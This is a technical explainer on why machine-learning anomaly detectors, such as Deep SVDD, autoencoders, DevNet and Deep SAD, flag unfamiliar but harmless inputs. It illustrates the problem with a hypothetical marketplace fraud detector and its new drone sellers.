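# Why anomaly detectors give high scores to unfamiliar but harmless inputs

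## What a normality model learns and how it scores an input

Anomaly detection is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with finding observations unlike most of the data. Banks use it to detect card fraud, factories to detect defective parts, and network operators to detect intruders. Examples of these anomalies are scarce and differ from one another, so developers usually train a *normality model* on ordinary data, which are plentiful. The model represents normal data, and software uses it to score how far a new input departs from them. A *novel benign input*, which is a harmless input of a kind that the training data lacked, also departs from them and often scores as high as a real anomaly.

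A hypothetical online marketplace, whose sellers have only ever sold laptops and phones, trains a fraud detector on two years of their accounts. Then the first drone sellers sign up. They are honest, but their prices follow a different pattern, they sell in bursts before holidays, and their buyers return more orders. The detector flags nearly all of them. *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar example, in which a product recommendation graph has laptops and smartphones in the training data and drones or smartglasses at test time.

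### From features to alarm

The software first turns each seller into a list of numbers x, the *features*: median price, listings per day, age of the account, and share of orders returned. A neural network then converts x into another vector, the *representation* z = φ(x), which is usually shorter. The software uses the representation to compute a single number, the *anomaly score* s(x), where higher means more abnormal. The marketplace picks a threshold T, and any seller with s(x) > T triggers an alarm.

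Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, sort detectors by how closely learning a representation is linked to scoring it. In the first group, a network produces the representation and an unrelated method then scores it. In the second, training shapes the representation to capture normality. In the third, a network learns to produce the score directly from the raw input. The representation matters because distances between raw features can be misleading. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a dog with fur like a certain cat's, which may be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than other breeds of cat are.

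The same review formally defines anomalies as the set of all x with p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of normal behaviour and τ is a small threshold. To set τ, one chooses a level α and finds the smallest region that holds a share of at least 1 − α of the normal data. Everything outside that region counts as anomalous. For a standard bell curve and α = 0.05, the region runs from −1.96 to 1.96. A larger α catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms.

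Practitioners rarely know p⁺, so they estimate all this from a sample. The marketplace might score 10,000 honest sellers it left out of the training data and set T so that only 100 of them score above it. It can then expect to flag about 1% of honest sellers. But the sample included only laptop and phone sellers, so this estimate doesn't apply to drone sellers.

Detectors differ mostly in how they compute the score s. Some measure distance from a centre. Deep SVDD, a standard example, trains a network φ to map normal data close to a fixed point c, and scores an input x by the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖². Others use reconstruction error. An autoencoder compresses the input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Because it was trained only on normal data, a poor reconstruction suggests an abnormal input. A third group looks for low density. The local outlier factor compares the density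 of data points around an input with the density around its neighbours, while an explicit density model p̂ gives the score −log p̂(x).

The fourth kind suits sequences and treats a low predicted probability of the next event as a sign of an anomaly. *DeepLog*, by Du, Li and colleagues, applies it to the logs that computer systems write. The system first reduces a line such as "Deletion of file1 complete" to its type by removing the file's name. A recurrent network then takes the last few types and ranks the candidates for the next one. If the type that actually follows is not among the top g candidates, the system reports an anomaly. Since a high probability means a normal event, taking −log of the probability gives a score that is higher for less expected events.

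These scores can disagree about the same input. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that the classical methods each use a different geometric notion of unusualness and capture the density of normal data only indirectly. For a drone seller with very high prices, an autoencoder may reconstruct the data with little error if price has its usual relationship to the other features, even though the same seller lies far from the centre in Deep SVDD. Choosing another score can therefore change which novel benign inputs trigger an alarm, but it adds no information about fraud, because none of the four formulas has a term for it.

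### Normal data alone, or a few labelled anomalies

A *one-class detector* trains on normal data only. A *weakly supervised detector* trains on normal or unlabelled data plus a few labelled anomalies, say forty frauds that the marketplace has confirmed. The labels enter through the loss function that training minimises. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 36 algorithms, lists Deep SVDD, autoencoders and the local outlier factor among the methods that use no anomaly labels, and DevNet and DeepSAD among the weakly supervised ones. The paper also uses "weak" for labels that are too coarse or wrong, but the relevant case here is what it calls incomplete supervision, in which only some of the anomalies are labelled.

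The older terms for training on normal data are inconsistent. Pang and colleagues call it "semi-supervised", but Ruff and colleagues find that confusing and reserve the term for training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data. Security researchers call training on normal data "zero-positive".

Data assumed to be entirely normal often contain some anomalies. Two years of seller accounts probably include some frauds that nobody noticed, so the data come from a mixture, (1 − η) parts normal and η parts anomalous, and the model learns to treat a little fraud as normal. Labels help with this up to a point, but they don't settle how to treat drones, because all forty confirmed frauds involved laptops or phones. Ruff and colleagues argue that labelled anomalies rarely represent anomalies in general, because an anomaly is by definition anything that isn't normal.

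### Unfamiliar, rare and harmful

An input is *unfamiliar* if the training data contained nothing like it, *rare* if few inputs of its kind occur, and *harmful* if it is what the user wants to catch. People often confuse these properties, and the word "anomaly" makes this more likely.

The drone sellers are unfamiliar and harmless. They are also rare at first, but if every fifth new seller deals in drones a year later, they will be common and, unless someone retrains the detector, exactly as unfamiliar as before, with the same scores. A dealer in refurbished laptops from the 1990s will stay rare but is slightly familiar, because the training data contain two or three such dealers. A fraudster who copies the prices, listings and delivery times of an honest phone seller is neither unfamiliar nor rare by any feature the detector has. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of security logs, describes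 attackers of this type, who work through otherwise legitimate operations that each give little evidence against them.

Ruff and colleagues draw a similar distinction with cats. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, which comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed, is an outlier. A newly bred kind of cat is a novelty, which belongs to a normal distribution that has changed. They then set the distinction aside because the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same and look for regions of low probability. That is reasonable in a survey of methods, but the distinction is central for someone who has to act on the alarms, because the dog and the new breed call for opposite responses and can't be told apart by their scores.

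The data alone also cannot establish what counts as harmful. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity* (2026) constructs a test in which a factory changes its specification, so parts that used to pass are now defects even though they look the same. Some users are looking for anomalies that are not harmful, such as a medical researcher searching for patients who survive a cancer unusually long. When the inputs are people, treating rare inputs as harmful can hurt them. Pang and colleagues warn that fraud and crime detectors may report members of under-represented groups simply because the data contain few of them.

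A detector measures how unfamiliar or rare an input is, but its user wants to find harmful inputs. The score works as a measure of harm when most harmful inputs are unfamiliar and most unfamiliar inputs are harmful. New kinds of honest seller break the second condition because they are unfamiliar but harmless.

### How normality shifts

*Normality shift* is a change in normal data between a model's training and its use. In *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) name software patches, new devices and new protocols as typical causes in computer networks. They define the shift as a change in the joint probability of inputs and labels over the normal data. This probability is the product of P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y|x), how likely such an input is to count as normal. They set aside changes in P(x) alone, arguing that these do not hurt a model's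 performance.

The drone sellers appear to contradict the claim, because the false alarms occur even though only P(x) has changed. An honest drone seller would also have counted as honest two years ago, had there been one. The claim would hold for a model that had the whole normal region right from the start, but a model trained without any drones cannot get that part of the region right. In practice, Han and colleagues instead test whether the distribution of the model's outputs on normal inputs has shifted, which can detect either kind of change.

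Shift takes three forms. The first is a new harmless category, such as the drone sellers. Pan and colleagues measured how this form affects BWGNN, a neural network that finds anomalies in graphs. When they included harmless categories in the test data that were missing from the training data, performance fell on all five datasets they tried.

In the second form, a familiar category appears under new conditions. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) lists lighting, an object's pose and its background as conditions that can change. Darkening a photograph of a defect-free product adds no defect, but it changes the features the model extracts. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) reports tests on images of manufactured goods with altered lighting and camera position. At the strongest settings, two detectors, CSAD and SALAD, scored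 most of the defect-free products above the median anomaly in unaltered images.

For this second form, *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes what a good detector should ignore. It treats each input as having two parts: one determines whether the input is anomalous, and the other holds stylistic features that depend on the environment. A detector that used only the first part would be unaffected by the lighting. It is doubtful that this split helps with the first form, because a drone seller's merchandise and way of trading are new, and a fraud detector has to examine both.

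The third form is gradual change over time. *AnoShift* (2022) built a benchmark from network traffic that decoy machines in and around Kyoto University collected from 2006 to 2015. It found that detection gets worse as the test data lie further in time from the training data. For example, a detector with a single feature that follows the standard bell curve might flag everything outside −1.96 to 1.96, which is 5% of normal inputs. If the average drifts upward by one standard deviation, the detector flags 17% of normal inputs, and after a drift of two standard deviations it flags 52%. An input at −1.5 still passes, although it is now 3.5 standard deviations below the average. Drift can produce both false alarms and missed anomalies, which is also what Han and colleagues expect of normality shift in security systems.

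### Counting the errors

Each input is either harmful or harmless, and the detector either raises an alarm or doesn't. For the marketplace the four outcomes are these:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraudulent seller** | True positive: the marketplace catches a fraud | False negative (type II error): the fraud goes through |
| **Honest seller** | False positive (type I error): the drone seller's account is frozen | True negative: business as usual |

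The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, or false positives divided by all harmless inputs. The share of anomalies that it catches is its detection rate, or recall. Both depend on T. Lower the threshold and the detector catches more frauds and freezes more honest accounts. (How many of the alarms turn out to be false depends also on how common fraud is.)

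Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every anomaly scores higher than every harmless input.

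A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm. *RankShift* (2026) presents a detector with an AUROC of 0.983 on logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer. At an alert level intended to allow a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught 21.3% of the anomalies, with an observed false positive rate of 4.6%. These results cannot all come from one ranking of the same inputs, because a detector with that catch rate and false positive rate can have an AUROC of at most 0.964. Either the alert rule orders the inputs differently from the score used to compute the AUROC, or the two tests used different samples.

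The average can also hide a complete failure on a small group. Suppose the marketplace tests its detector on some frauds and 1,000 honest sellers, of whom 980 sell laptops and phones and 20 sell drones. Every fraud scores higher than all the laptop and phone sellers but lower than all the drone sellers. The AUROC is 0.98, but any threshold low enough to catch even one fraud also flags all 20 drone sellers.

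## Why limited normal data makes unfamiliar inputs look abnormal

The drone sellers in that example score higher than every fraud, although nobody trained the detector to give drone sellers high scores. Training fits a one-class detector only to the inputs in its sample, and its scores for all other inputs are a side effect of that fit.

### A boundary around the sample

Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from a fixed point c, is the simplest case. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, train the network by choosing weights W that minimise

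(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖²

The first term is the average squared distance between c and the representations of the n training inputs. The second adds up the squared weights of every layer l, and the constant λ sets how strongly training discourages large weights. Ruff and colleagues fix c before training by averaging the untrained network's outputs on some of the training data. Choosing a threshold then means choosing the radius of a sphere around c.

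Each xᵢ in the formula is a training record. A category missing from the sample contributes no term, so the loss does not depend on how far from c the network maps it. A drone seller tends to end up far from c because training requires the network to cancel out only the differences among laptop and phone sellers, so that they all map to nearly the same point. The differences between those sellers and drone sellers can remain in the representation and add to the distance.

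The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the autoencoder's copy of x, has the same problem. Suppose each seller has two features, price level and return rate, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Among laptop and phone sellers, the two are always equal and between 1 and 6, so these sellers lie on a line. An autoencoder whose middle layer holds a single number can store a seller's position on that line, and it copies a seller at (4, 4) perfectly. An honest drone seller at (2, 6) is off the line, and the nearest point the autoencoder can produce is (4, 4), so the error is 2² + 2² = 8. If the sample had included drone sellers, their errors would have counted towards the loss, and training would have given up some accuracy on phone sellers to copy drone sellers more accurately.

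Ruff and colleagues also prove that a Deep SVDD network can bring the distance term of its objective to zero by outputting c for every input. It can do this whenever a hidden layer has a bias term, which is a constant that the layer adds whatever the input is. They call this *hypersphere collapse* and advise leaving bias terms out. A collapsed detector accepts every input, including drone sellers and frauds. The distance term therefore doesn't by itself make the network separate some inputs from others. The separation comes from restrictions on the network, which were not chosen with drone sellers in mind.

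### How much of normal is missing

A sample contains some evidence about what it lacks. Take a larger marketplace that sells all sorts of goods and trains its detector on 10,000 honest sellers. It sorts them by what they sell and finds 120 categories with exactly one seller each. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next honest seller belongs to an unseen category at

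(number of categories that occur once) / (sample size) = 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

Out of the next million honest sellers, about 12,000 would then belong to categories the detector has never met, before anything has drifted.

This works because a record removed at random is in the same position as a new seller who arrives after a sample of 9,999. The other 9,999 records contain no seller of the same category only if the removed record is one of the 120, which has a probability of exactly 1.2%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) explains that the estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a sample one record smaller, and that its bias for the full sample of n records is at most 2/(n + 1), here 0.02 percentage points. The marketplace doesn't need to know how many categories exist or how common each one is.

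Chance adds more error than bias does. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the least favourable distribution, the expected squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For 10,000 records, that gives a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points. The error in the example is much smaller than in this worst case. A count of 120 varies by about 11 from sample to sample, which moves the estimate by 0.1 percentage points.

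*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers one question fifteen times. The answers have six distinct meanings, three of which occur only once. Dividing these three singletons by the fifteen answers gives a 20% estimated probability that the next answer will have a new meaning, close to the true value of 21% in the example. But with only fifteen answers, one more singleton would have raised the estimate to 27%. The paper pulls the estimate towards 50% when singletons make up much of the sample, so that the estimate is less extreme when there is little evidence.

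Collecting more data reduces the share of unfamiliar inputs only slowly. A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new categories will appear in further records, and it is reliable up to about a doubling of the sample. If 60 categories occur twice in the marketplace's data, about 12 of the next 1,000 sellers should belong to unseen categories, with about 11 such categories among them. Adding all 1,000 sellers to the training data would lower the share of sellers in unseen categories only from 1.2% to about 1.1%.

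The estimate assumes that the records are independent draws from the same mix of sellers that the detector will receive in use. If one drone wholesaler opens ten accounts, drones no longer count as a category with a single example, and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate also treats one example of a category as enough, but a neural network usually needs more. By the same method, the chance that the next seller belongs to a category with exactly one example is 2 × 60 / 10,000, or another 1.2%.

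An unseen category does not always trigger an alarm, either. Suppose all 12,000 unfamiliar sellers score above the familiar ones, and the marketplace has set its threshold to flag 1% of familiar sellers. It then raises 9,880 false alarms on familiar sellers and 12,000 on unfamiliar ones, for a total of 21,880, more than twice the 10,000 it planned for. Setting the threshold on a fresh random sample, which would include unseen categories, would keep the total to 10,000, but practically all of those false alarms would fall on unfamiliar sellers.

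### Why normal data cannot say which differences matter

The 1.2% also depends on how the marketplace sorts its sellers. Hardly anything is missing if all electronics count as one category, but almost every new seller is unfamiliar if each combination of goods, region and web browser counts separately. The right sorting depends on which differences are related to fraud, and records of honest sellers do not contain that information.

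Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argue that an image anomaly detector should flag changes in what they call semantic factors, such as the identity of an object, and ignore changes in the camera or in image compression. Which factors count as semantic depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for software that classifies scenes, but software that recognises objects should treat the bed as normal, whatever room it is in.

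*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* has an example small enough to check by hand. Normal inputs have three features, with x₁ = x₂ between 0 and 1, while x₃ describes the environment and happens to be 0 in all the training data. The paper compares three encoders:

| Encoder keeps | Normal input in a new environment, (1, 1, 1) | Anomaly in the old environment, (1, 1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
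| x₁ only | distance 0, accepted | distance 0, missed |
| x₁ and x₂ | distance 0, accepted | distance 0.5, caught |
| all three | distance 1, false alarm | distance 0.5, caught |

The table's inputs and distances are calculated here from the paper's set-up, with distance measured to the nearest possible training input. The second encoder is the right one in this example, but the training data cannot show that it is better than the third, because x₃ never varies and the two encoders give the same distances on every training record. If x₃ instead recorded whether a package's seal was broken, it would also be 0 in all the normal data, but the third encoder would be the right one. Choosing between them requires further information about whether a change in x₃ makes an input abnormal. Data from several environments, which training for invariance relies on, is one way to supply it.

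A background that never changes can even determine the whole representation. A feature with the same non-zero value in every training record acts like a bias term, and Ruff and colleagues proved that a bias term is enough for collapse. Suppose the representation is a single number, c is 1, and every training photograph has a background brightness of 1. A network that outputs only the brightness has a distance of zero on the whole training set. If the background then darkens to 0.4, every product scores 0.36, whether sound or defective. Trained networks may not go nearly this far, but the distance term does not penalise them for relying partly on the background.

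This is also why a single irrelevant feature can cause both false alarms and missed anomalies. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* describes a bank where most transactions take place during business hours. A detector that relies on the time of day flags honest customers who make transactions at night and misses fraud committed at noon.

Even when the relevant features are all present, irrelevant ones can outweigh them. In the lecture *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) lists this weakness for distance and reconstruction scores, and describes density scores as vulnerable to "nuisance novelty". For example, in a photograph of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, darkening every pixel by 0.05, which a viewer would barely notice, moves the image by a squared distance of 10,000 × 0.05² = 25. A scratch that changes 50 pixels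 by 0.5 moves it by only 12.5. Learned representations are supposed to correct this, but they do so only for the kinds of variation that training covered.

### Unfamiliar inputs that score too low

One-class detectors sometimes miss new kinds of fraud because unfamiliar inputs don't always score high. In the two-feature example, a fraudster at (9, 9) has more expensive goods and more returns than anyone in the training data, but the point lies on the same line as the honest sellers, so a linear autoencoder copies it with an error of zero. Widening the middle layer makes this worse. With no compression, as Ruff and colleagues point out, an autoencoder learns to copy its input, and it then copies frauds as well as anything else. With too much compression, it returns the average input every time. Choosing a width in between is difficult without anomalies to test it on.

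Density models can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to their own training data. In the best-known case, cited by Ahmed and Courville, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than those photographs.

Part of the difficulty is that density differs from probability. Dietterich, drawing on work by Le Lan and Dinh, explains that a probability belongs to a region, and that deep density models stretch and squeeze the space so much that the density at one point is a poor guide to the region around it. Suppose a feature of sellers is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 across that range, so no value is unusual. If we square it, the density of the new feature y is 1/(2√y), which is 5 for a seller who was at 0.1 and about 0.56 for a seller who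 was at 0.9. The first seller now looks nine times as likely as the second, although neither seller has changed.

High dimensions can make an atypical input look more normal than typical ones, even without any stretching. For 1,000 independent features that each follow the standard bell curve, the score −log p is about 1,419 for a typical training input and about 919 for an input that is exactly average in every feature. No real input is that average, so a blank input with those values would look more normal than any real one.

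Deep SVDD can make the same kind of mistake. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that its training pulls normal data towards c without spreading them evenly around it, which can leave a large part of the sphere empty. An anomaly that lands there is inside the boundary, so Deep SVDD classifies it as normal even though no normal input is near it.

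### The familiarity hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) offer an explanation for both kinds of error, at least for images. They study neural networks that learn to classify some kinds of object and then have to notice when a photograph shows an object from a new class. The network computes a representation z and, for each known class, a weighted sum of its entries, called a *logit*. When even the largest logit is low, the object probably belongs to a new class. According to the hypothesis, the logit is low mainly because the image lacks features the network has learned, and only to a small extent because the network has detected anything new.

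They first counted the features that images strongly activated in a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Images from those six classes activated about ten features on average, and images from the other four classes activated about six. They then blurred the objects in another set of photographs to find out which features respond to the object itself, and traced how each type of feature affected the logit for 857 images of new classes. In the image that looked most novel, missing object features accounted for a 6.2 drop in the logit, features that a familiar object would normally suppress accounted for 1.1, and everything else accounted for less than 0.2. Across all the images, missing object features explained virtually all the variation in the score.

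If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a familiar object should cause a false alarm. The blurred photographs are only a rough test of this, because heavy blur is not the same as hiding part of an object. The AUROC for telling new classes from known ones was 0.67 with sharp images of the known objects and 0.54 with blurred ones, so the blurred familiar objects scored almost as high as the new ones. Separation was already poor with sharp images, but the drop is in the predicted direction.

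Another test compared the largest logit with the Mahalanobis distance, which uses every feature in z, including those irrelevant to the class. On CIFAR-10, the logit achieved an AUROC of 0.88 and the distance 0.60. Dietterich and Guyer take this as evidence for the hypothesis, but the same result would follow if irrelevant features obscured the relevant ones in the distance.

Adding 80 classes to the training data also raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89 in experiments with ten known classes from the larger CIFAR-100 collection. But these experiments treat any new class as something to detect, so a detector that improves in this way gives new categories higher scores relative to known ones, which is the opposite of what the marketplace wants for its drone sellers.

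These models are classifiers, but a similar argument applies to Deep SVDD, a one-class detector. A network with no bias terms and the usual activation functions maps an input of all zeros to zero, and maps an input that activates few of its learned features to somewhere near zero. The input's anomaly score, which is its squared distance from the center c, is then about ‖c‖², whatever the reason for the weak activation. An honest drone seller and a new kind of fraud could therefore get nearly the same score. This is a deduction from the architecture, and how often it happens in practice would have to be measured.

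Missing features also explain some of the low scores. Dietterich and Guyer note that if a photograph shows a new object next to a familiar one, the familiar object activates all the expected features and the new one goes unnoticed. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Going Beyond Familiar Features for Deep Anomaly Detection*, tried to fix this by adding a second score for whatever in the image the network's computation leaves unexplained. They report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult benchmarks and an average AUROC of 0.953 over eight datasets, compared with 0.938 for the best earlier method.

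One of their results is evidence against this, however. On MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured goods with small defects, their method scored 0.893 and an older one, PatchCore, scored 0.991. PatchCore compares small patches of the image with patches from normal images. A scratch replaces part of the normal surface, so at the scale of a patch, a new feature nearly always means that a familiar one is missing.

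It is also unclear how much new information the networks fail to pick up. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that some of it reaches the representation, but that small weights in the final layer then suppress it because it doesn't help tell the known classes apart. Their method uses the features from before and after that step, and both sets contributed in their tests. If they are right, the hypothesis describes the usual scores better than it describes what the networks can pick up.

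### When to expect which error

An unfamiliar input's anomaly score depends most on how closely the input resembles the training data. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) found that, for a model trained on handwritten digits, characters from other alphabets are harder to detect as unfamiliar than images of noise, because they share strokes with the digits. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new categories so close to the known ones that a model confidently mistakes them for familiar. On a marketplace for laptops and phones, an honest tablet seller would probably get a lower anomaly score because of this resemblance, and so would a fraudster who poses as a phone seller.

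Beyond that, it depends on the score:

| Score | A harmless newcomer scores too high when | A harmful newcomer scores too low when |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a centre | it differs in ways that training never had to cancel out | it lands in an empty part of the sphere, or the network has partly collapsed |
| Reconstruction error | familiar features occur in a new combination | the middle layer is wide, or the input continues the normal pattern to an extreme |
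| Low density | an irrelevant feature has a new value | it is close to average in everything, or the model has distorted the space around it |
| Missing familiar features | something hides or replaces what the model expects | the expected features are all there, with something new beside them |

The same detector can score a harmless input too high and a harmful one too low. The two-feature autoencoder gives the honest drone seller at (2, 6) a score of 8 and the fraudster at (9, 9) a score of 0.

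## What a few labelled anomalies do to the score

If some of the marketplace's forty confirmed frauds resembled the seller at (9, 9), a detector trained with those labels could learn to give such sellers a high score instead of 0. Weakly supervised detectors are designed to do this. None of the forty labels gives direct information about the honest drone seller at (2, 6), but training with them still changes that seller's score, because it alters the representation the network computes for every input.

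### What the losses constrain

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extended Deep SVDD to labelled data. Their method, Deep SAD, chooses the weights W that minimise

1/(n + m) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + η/(n + m) Σⱼ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ; W) − c‖²)^(ỹⱼ) + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖²

The first and last sums come from Deep SVDD, and the first now runs over n unlabelled inputs, most of which Ruff and colleagues assume to be normal. The middle sum is new and runs over m labelled inputs, weighted by a constant η. An input known to be normal has the label ỹ = +1 and adds its squared distance, as an unlabelled input does. A known anomaly has ỹ = −1, and the exponent turns its squared distance into the inverse.

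With η = 1, a labelled fraud at distance 1 from c adds 1 to the middle sum, a fraud at distance 2 adds 0.25, and a fraud at distance 10 adds 0.01. Training therefore moves frauds away from the centre, but moving them further once they are well outside barely lowers the loss. Ruff and colleagues also tried subtracting the squared distance, but that loss has no lower limit and the optimisation diverged. The loss depends only on a fraud's distance from c, so frauds can lie in any direction and need not form a cluster.

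A label has little effect if the fraud looks like many honest sellers. Suppose one labelled fraud has exactly the same features as 100 unlabelled sellers. The network has to put all of them at the same distance d from the centre, so they contribute 100d² + 1/d² to the loss. This is smallest at d ≈ 0.32, so the fraud stays close to the centre.

DevNet, which *Deep Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2019) introduced, learns the score directly. A later version, *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2021), describes the last step as a single linear unit, so the score is a weighted sum of the entries of the representation, plus a constant. During training, the software draws a set of reference scores from a bell curve and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then expresses each input's score as a deviation, dev(x) = (s(x) − μ)/σ, and the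 loss for that input is

(1 − y) |dev(x)| + y max(0, a − dev(x))

Here y is 1 for a labelled anomaly and 0 for everything else, including unlabelled records. A record with y = 0 adds to the loss if it deviates from the reference mean in either direction. A labelled anomaly adds to the loss only if its deviation is below a, which DevNet sets to 5, so a fraud with a deviation of 5 and one with a deviation of 50 both add nothing.

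The DevNet paper equates a = 5 with a significance level of about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, which counts both tails of the bell curve. The upper tail alone contains half as much. Neither number is a false positive rate for honest sellers, because the bell curve supplies only the reference scores. The loss does not make honest sellers' scores follow that curve, especially when the sellers were not in the training data.

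*Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data* (2024) writes the Deep SAD loss in a similar form, (1 − y)ℓ + y/ℓ, where ℓ is the squared distance from c. In both methods, the labels constrain the scores of the forty labelled frauds and, through the shared weights, the scores of similar inputs. Neither term of either loss includes any drone sellers.

### Newcomers on either side of the boundary

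For example, a fraud detector might use two features, where x measures how often a seller's buyers return their orders and y measures how strongly the seller's sales bunch before holidays. Both are scaled so that a typical phone seller is at (0, 0). The confirmed frauds have many returns but steady sales, so they lie near (4, 0). A simple classifier trained on these two groups could learn the score sigmoid(2x − 4), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The boundary, where the score is 0.5, is the vertical line x = 2.

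| Seller | Position | Classifier's score | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical phone seller | (0, 0) | 0.018 | 0 |
| Confirmed fraud | (4, 0) | 0.982 | 4 |
| Honest drone seller | (5, 6) | 0.998 | 7.8 |
| Honest seller of Christmas trees | (−5, 6) | 0.0000008 | 7.8 |

The drone seller scores higher than the frauds the classifier trained on. The tree seller, whose buyers hardly ever return anything, scores far lower than the typical phone seller. Both newcomers are equally far from all the honest sellers in the training data, and a detector that flags everything more than 2 units from (0, 0) would flag both. The classifier's error depends on which side of the boundary a newcomer falls. A new kind of fraud at (−5, 6) would pass as easily as the tree seller.

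Both scores are *overconfident*: they are extreme although the training data give little evidence about such inputs. If every seller in the training data has y = 0, then sigmoid(2x + wy − 4) fits those data equally well for any weight w. With w = −2, the drone seller's score falls from 0.998 to 0.002, and with w = 3, the tree seller's rises to 0.982, the same as a confirmed fraud's. A penalty on large weights sets w to 0 whether or not holiday sales are a sign of fraud.

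DevNet can make the same error on a different scale. If the reference mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, a score of 1.25x gives the phone sellers 0 and the frauds 5, as the loss requires. The drone seller then gets 6.25 and the tree seller −6.25. In training, a deviation of −6.25 for a normal input would have added as much to the loss as +6.25, but in use only high scores trigger an alarm.

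*Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion* (2023), which uses Deep SAD to test whether an image came from a particular generator, contrasts logistic regression, the type of classifier in the example, with anomaly detection. Logistic regression gives unbounded decision areas, while anomaly detection methods aim for a bounded area around the normal data. A bounded area protects against new frauds on every side of the normal data, but it also causes false alarms there.

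### Far from the training data

The classifier in the example is a straight line passed through a sigmoid. Deep networks are more flexible, but many behave the same way far from their training data. The units in a ReLU network keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions. Inside region l, its class outputs are a linear function of the input plus a constant, f(x) = Vₗx + aₗ. A softmax converts these outputs to probabilities, and the largest is the network's confidence.

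Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved a theorem about such networks. If no matrix Vₗ has two identical rows, then for almost every input x there is a class k such that

exp f_k(αx) / Σᵣ exp f_r(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

Multiplying the input by ever larger numbers α moves it away from the origin along a ray. The ray crosses only finitely many region boundaries, so beyond some point it stays in one region. There, each output rises or falls at a constant rate, and the gap between the output with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, unless two outputs tie for the highest rate. In the two-feature example, ties occur only in the directions straight up and straight down from (0, 0), where x never changes and the score stays at 0.018.

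The theorem doesn't determine which class the network becomes confident in, so a distant, unfamiliar input may get an anomaly score near 1 or near 0. It also describes only what happens as α grows without bound, and gives no distance at which confidence reaches a level such as 0.99. Real inputs often can't grow without bound, since a pixel has a maximum brightness and a return rate cannot exceed 100%. The proof covers convolutions and the usual pooling layers, but not networks whose activations level off or networks that rescale every input to a fixed length.

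The same geometry affects a distance score differently. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) uses the fact that, when the encoder φ is piecewise linear, the Deep SVDD score along any straight line is quadratic within each linear region. This also holds for Deep SAD, which differs from Deep SVDD only in how it trains the encoder. Because the score is a squared distance, it eventually rises along a ray in any direction that changes the representation, so unfamiliar inputs far enough out in those directions score high. In a direction that leaves the representation unchanged, the score stays flat however far the input is from the training data.

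### When the encoder discards what is new

In *feature collapse*, an encoder keeps what separates its training groups and discards the rest, so clearly different inputs get nearly the same representation. (It is milder than the hypersphere collapse of Deep SVDD, where all inputs end up at c.) Suppose the encoder in the two-feature example keeps only the return rate, z = x. A drone seller at (4, 6) and a fraud at (4, 0) then both have the representation 4. Anything computed from z, such as a distance, a density or a classifier's probability, is therefore the same for both. To separate them, a detector would need the feature y, which is in the raw data but not in z.

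Training can produce this in two ways. The error signal for the weight on y is proportional to y, so if y is 0 in every training record, the signal is 0 and only the penalty on large weights shrinks the weight, a little at each step. More often, y varies, but in the same way among honest sellers and frauds. The network then has to cancel out y to pull the honest sellers towards one point, and keeping y would not help it separate the labelled frauds.

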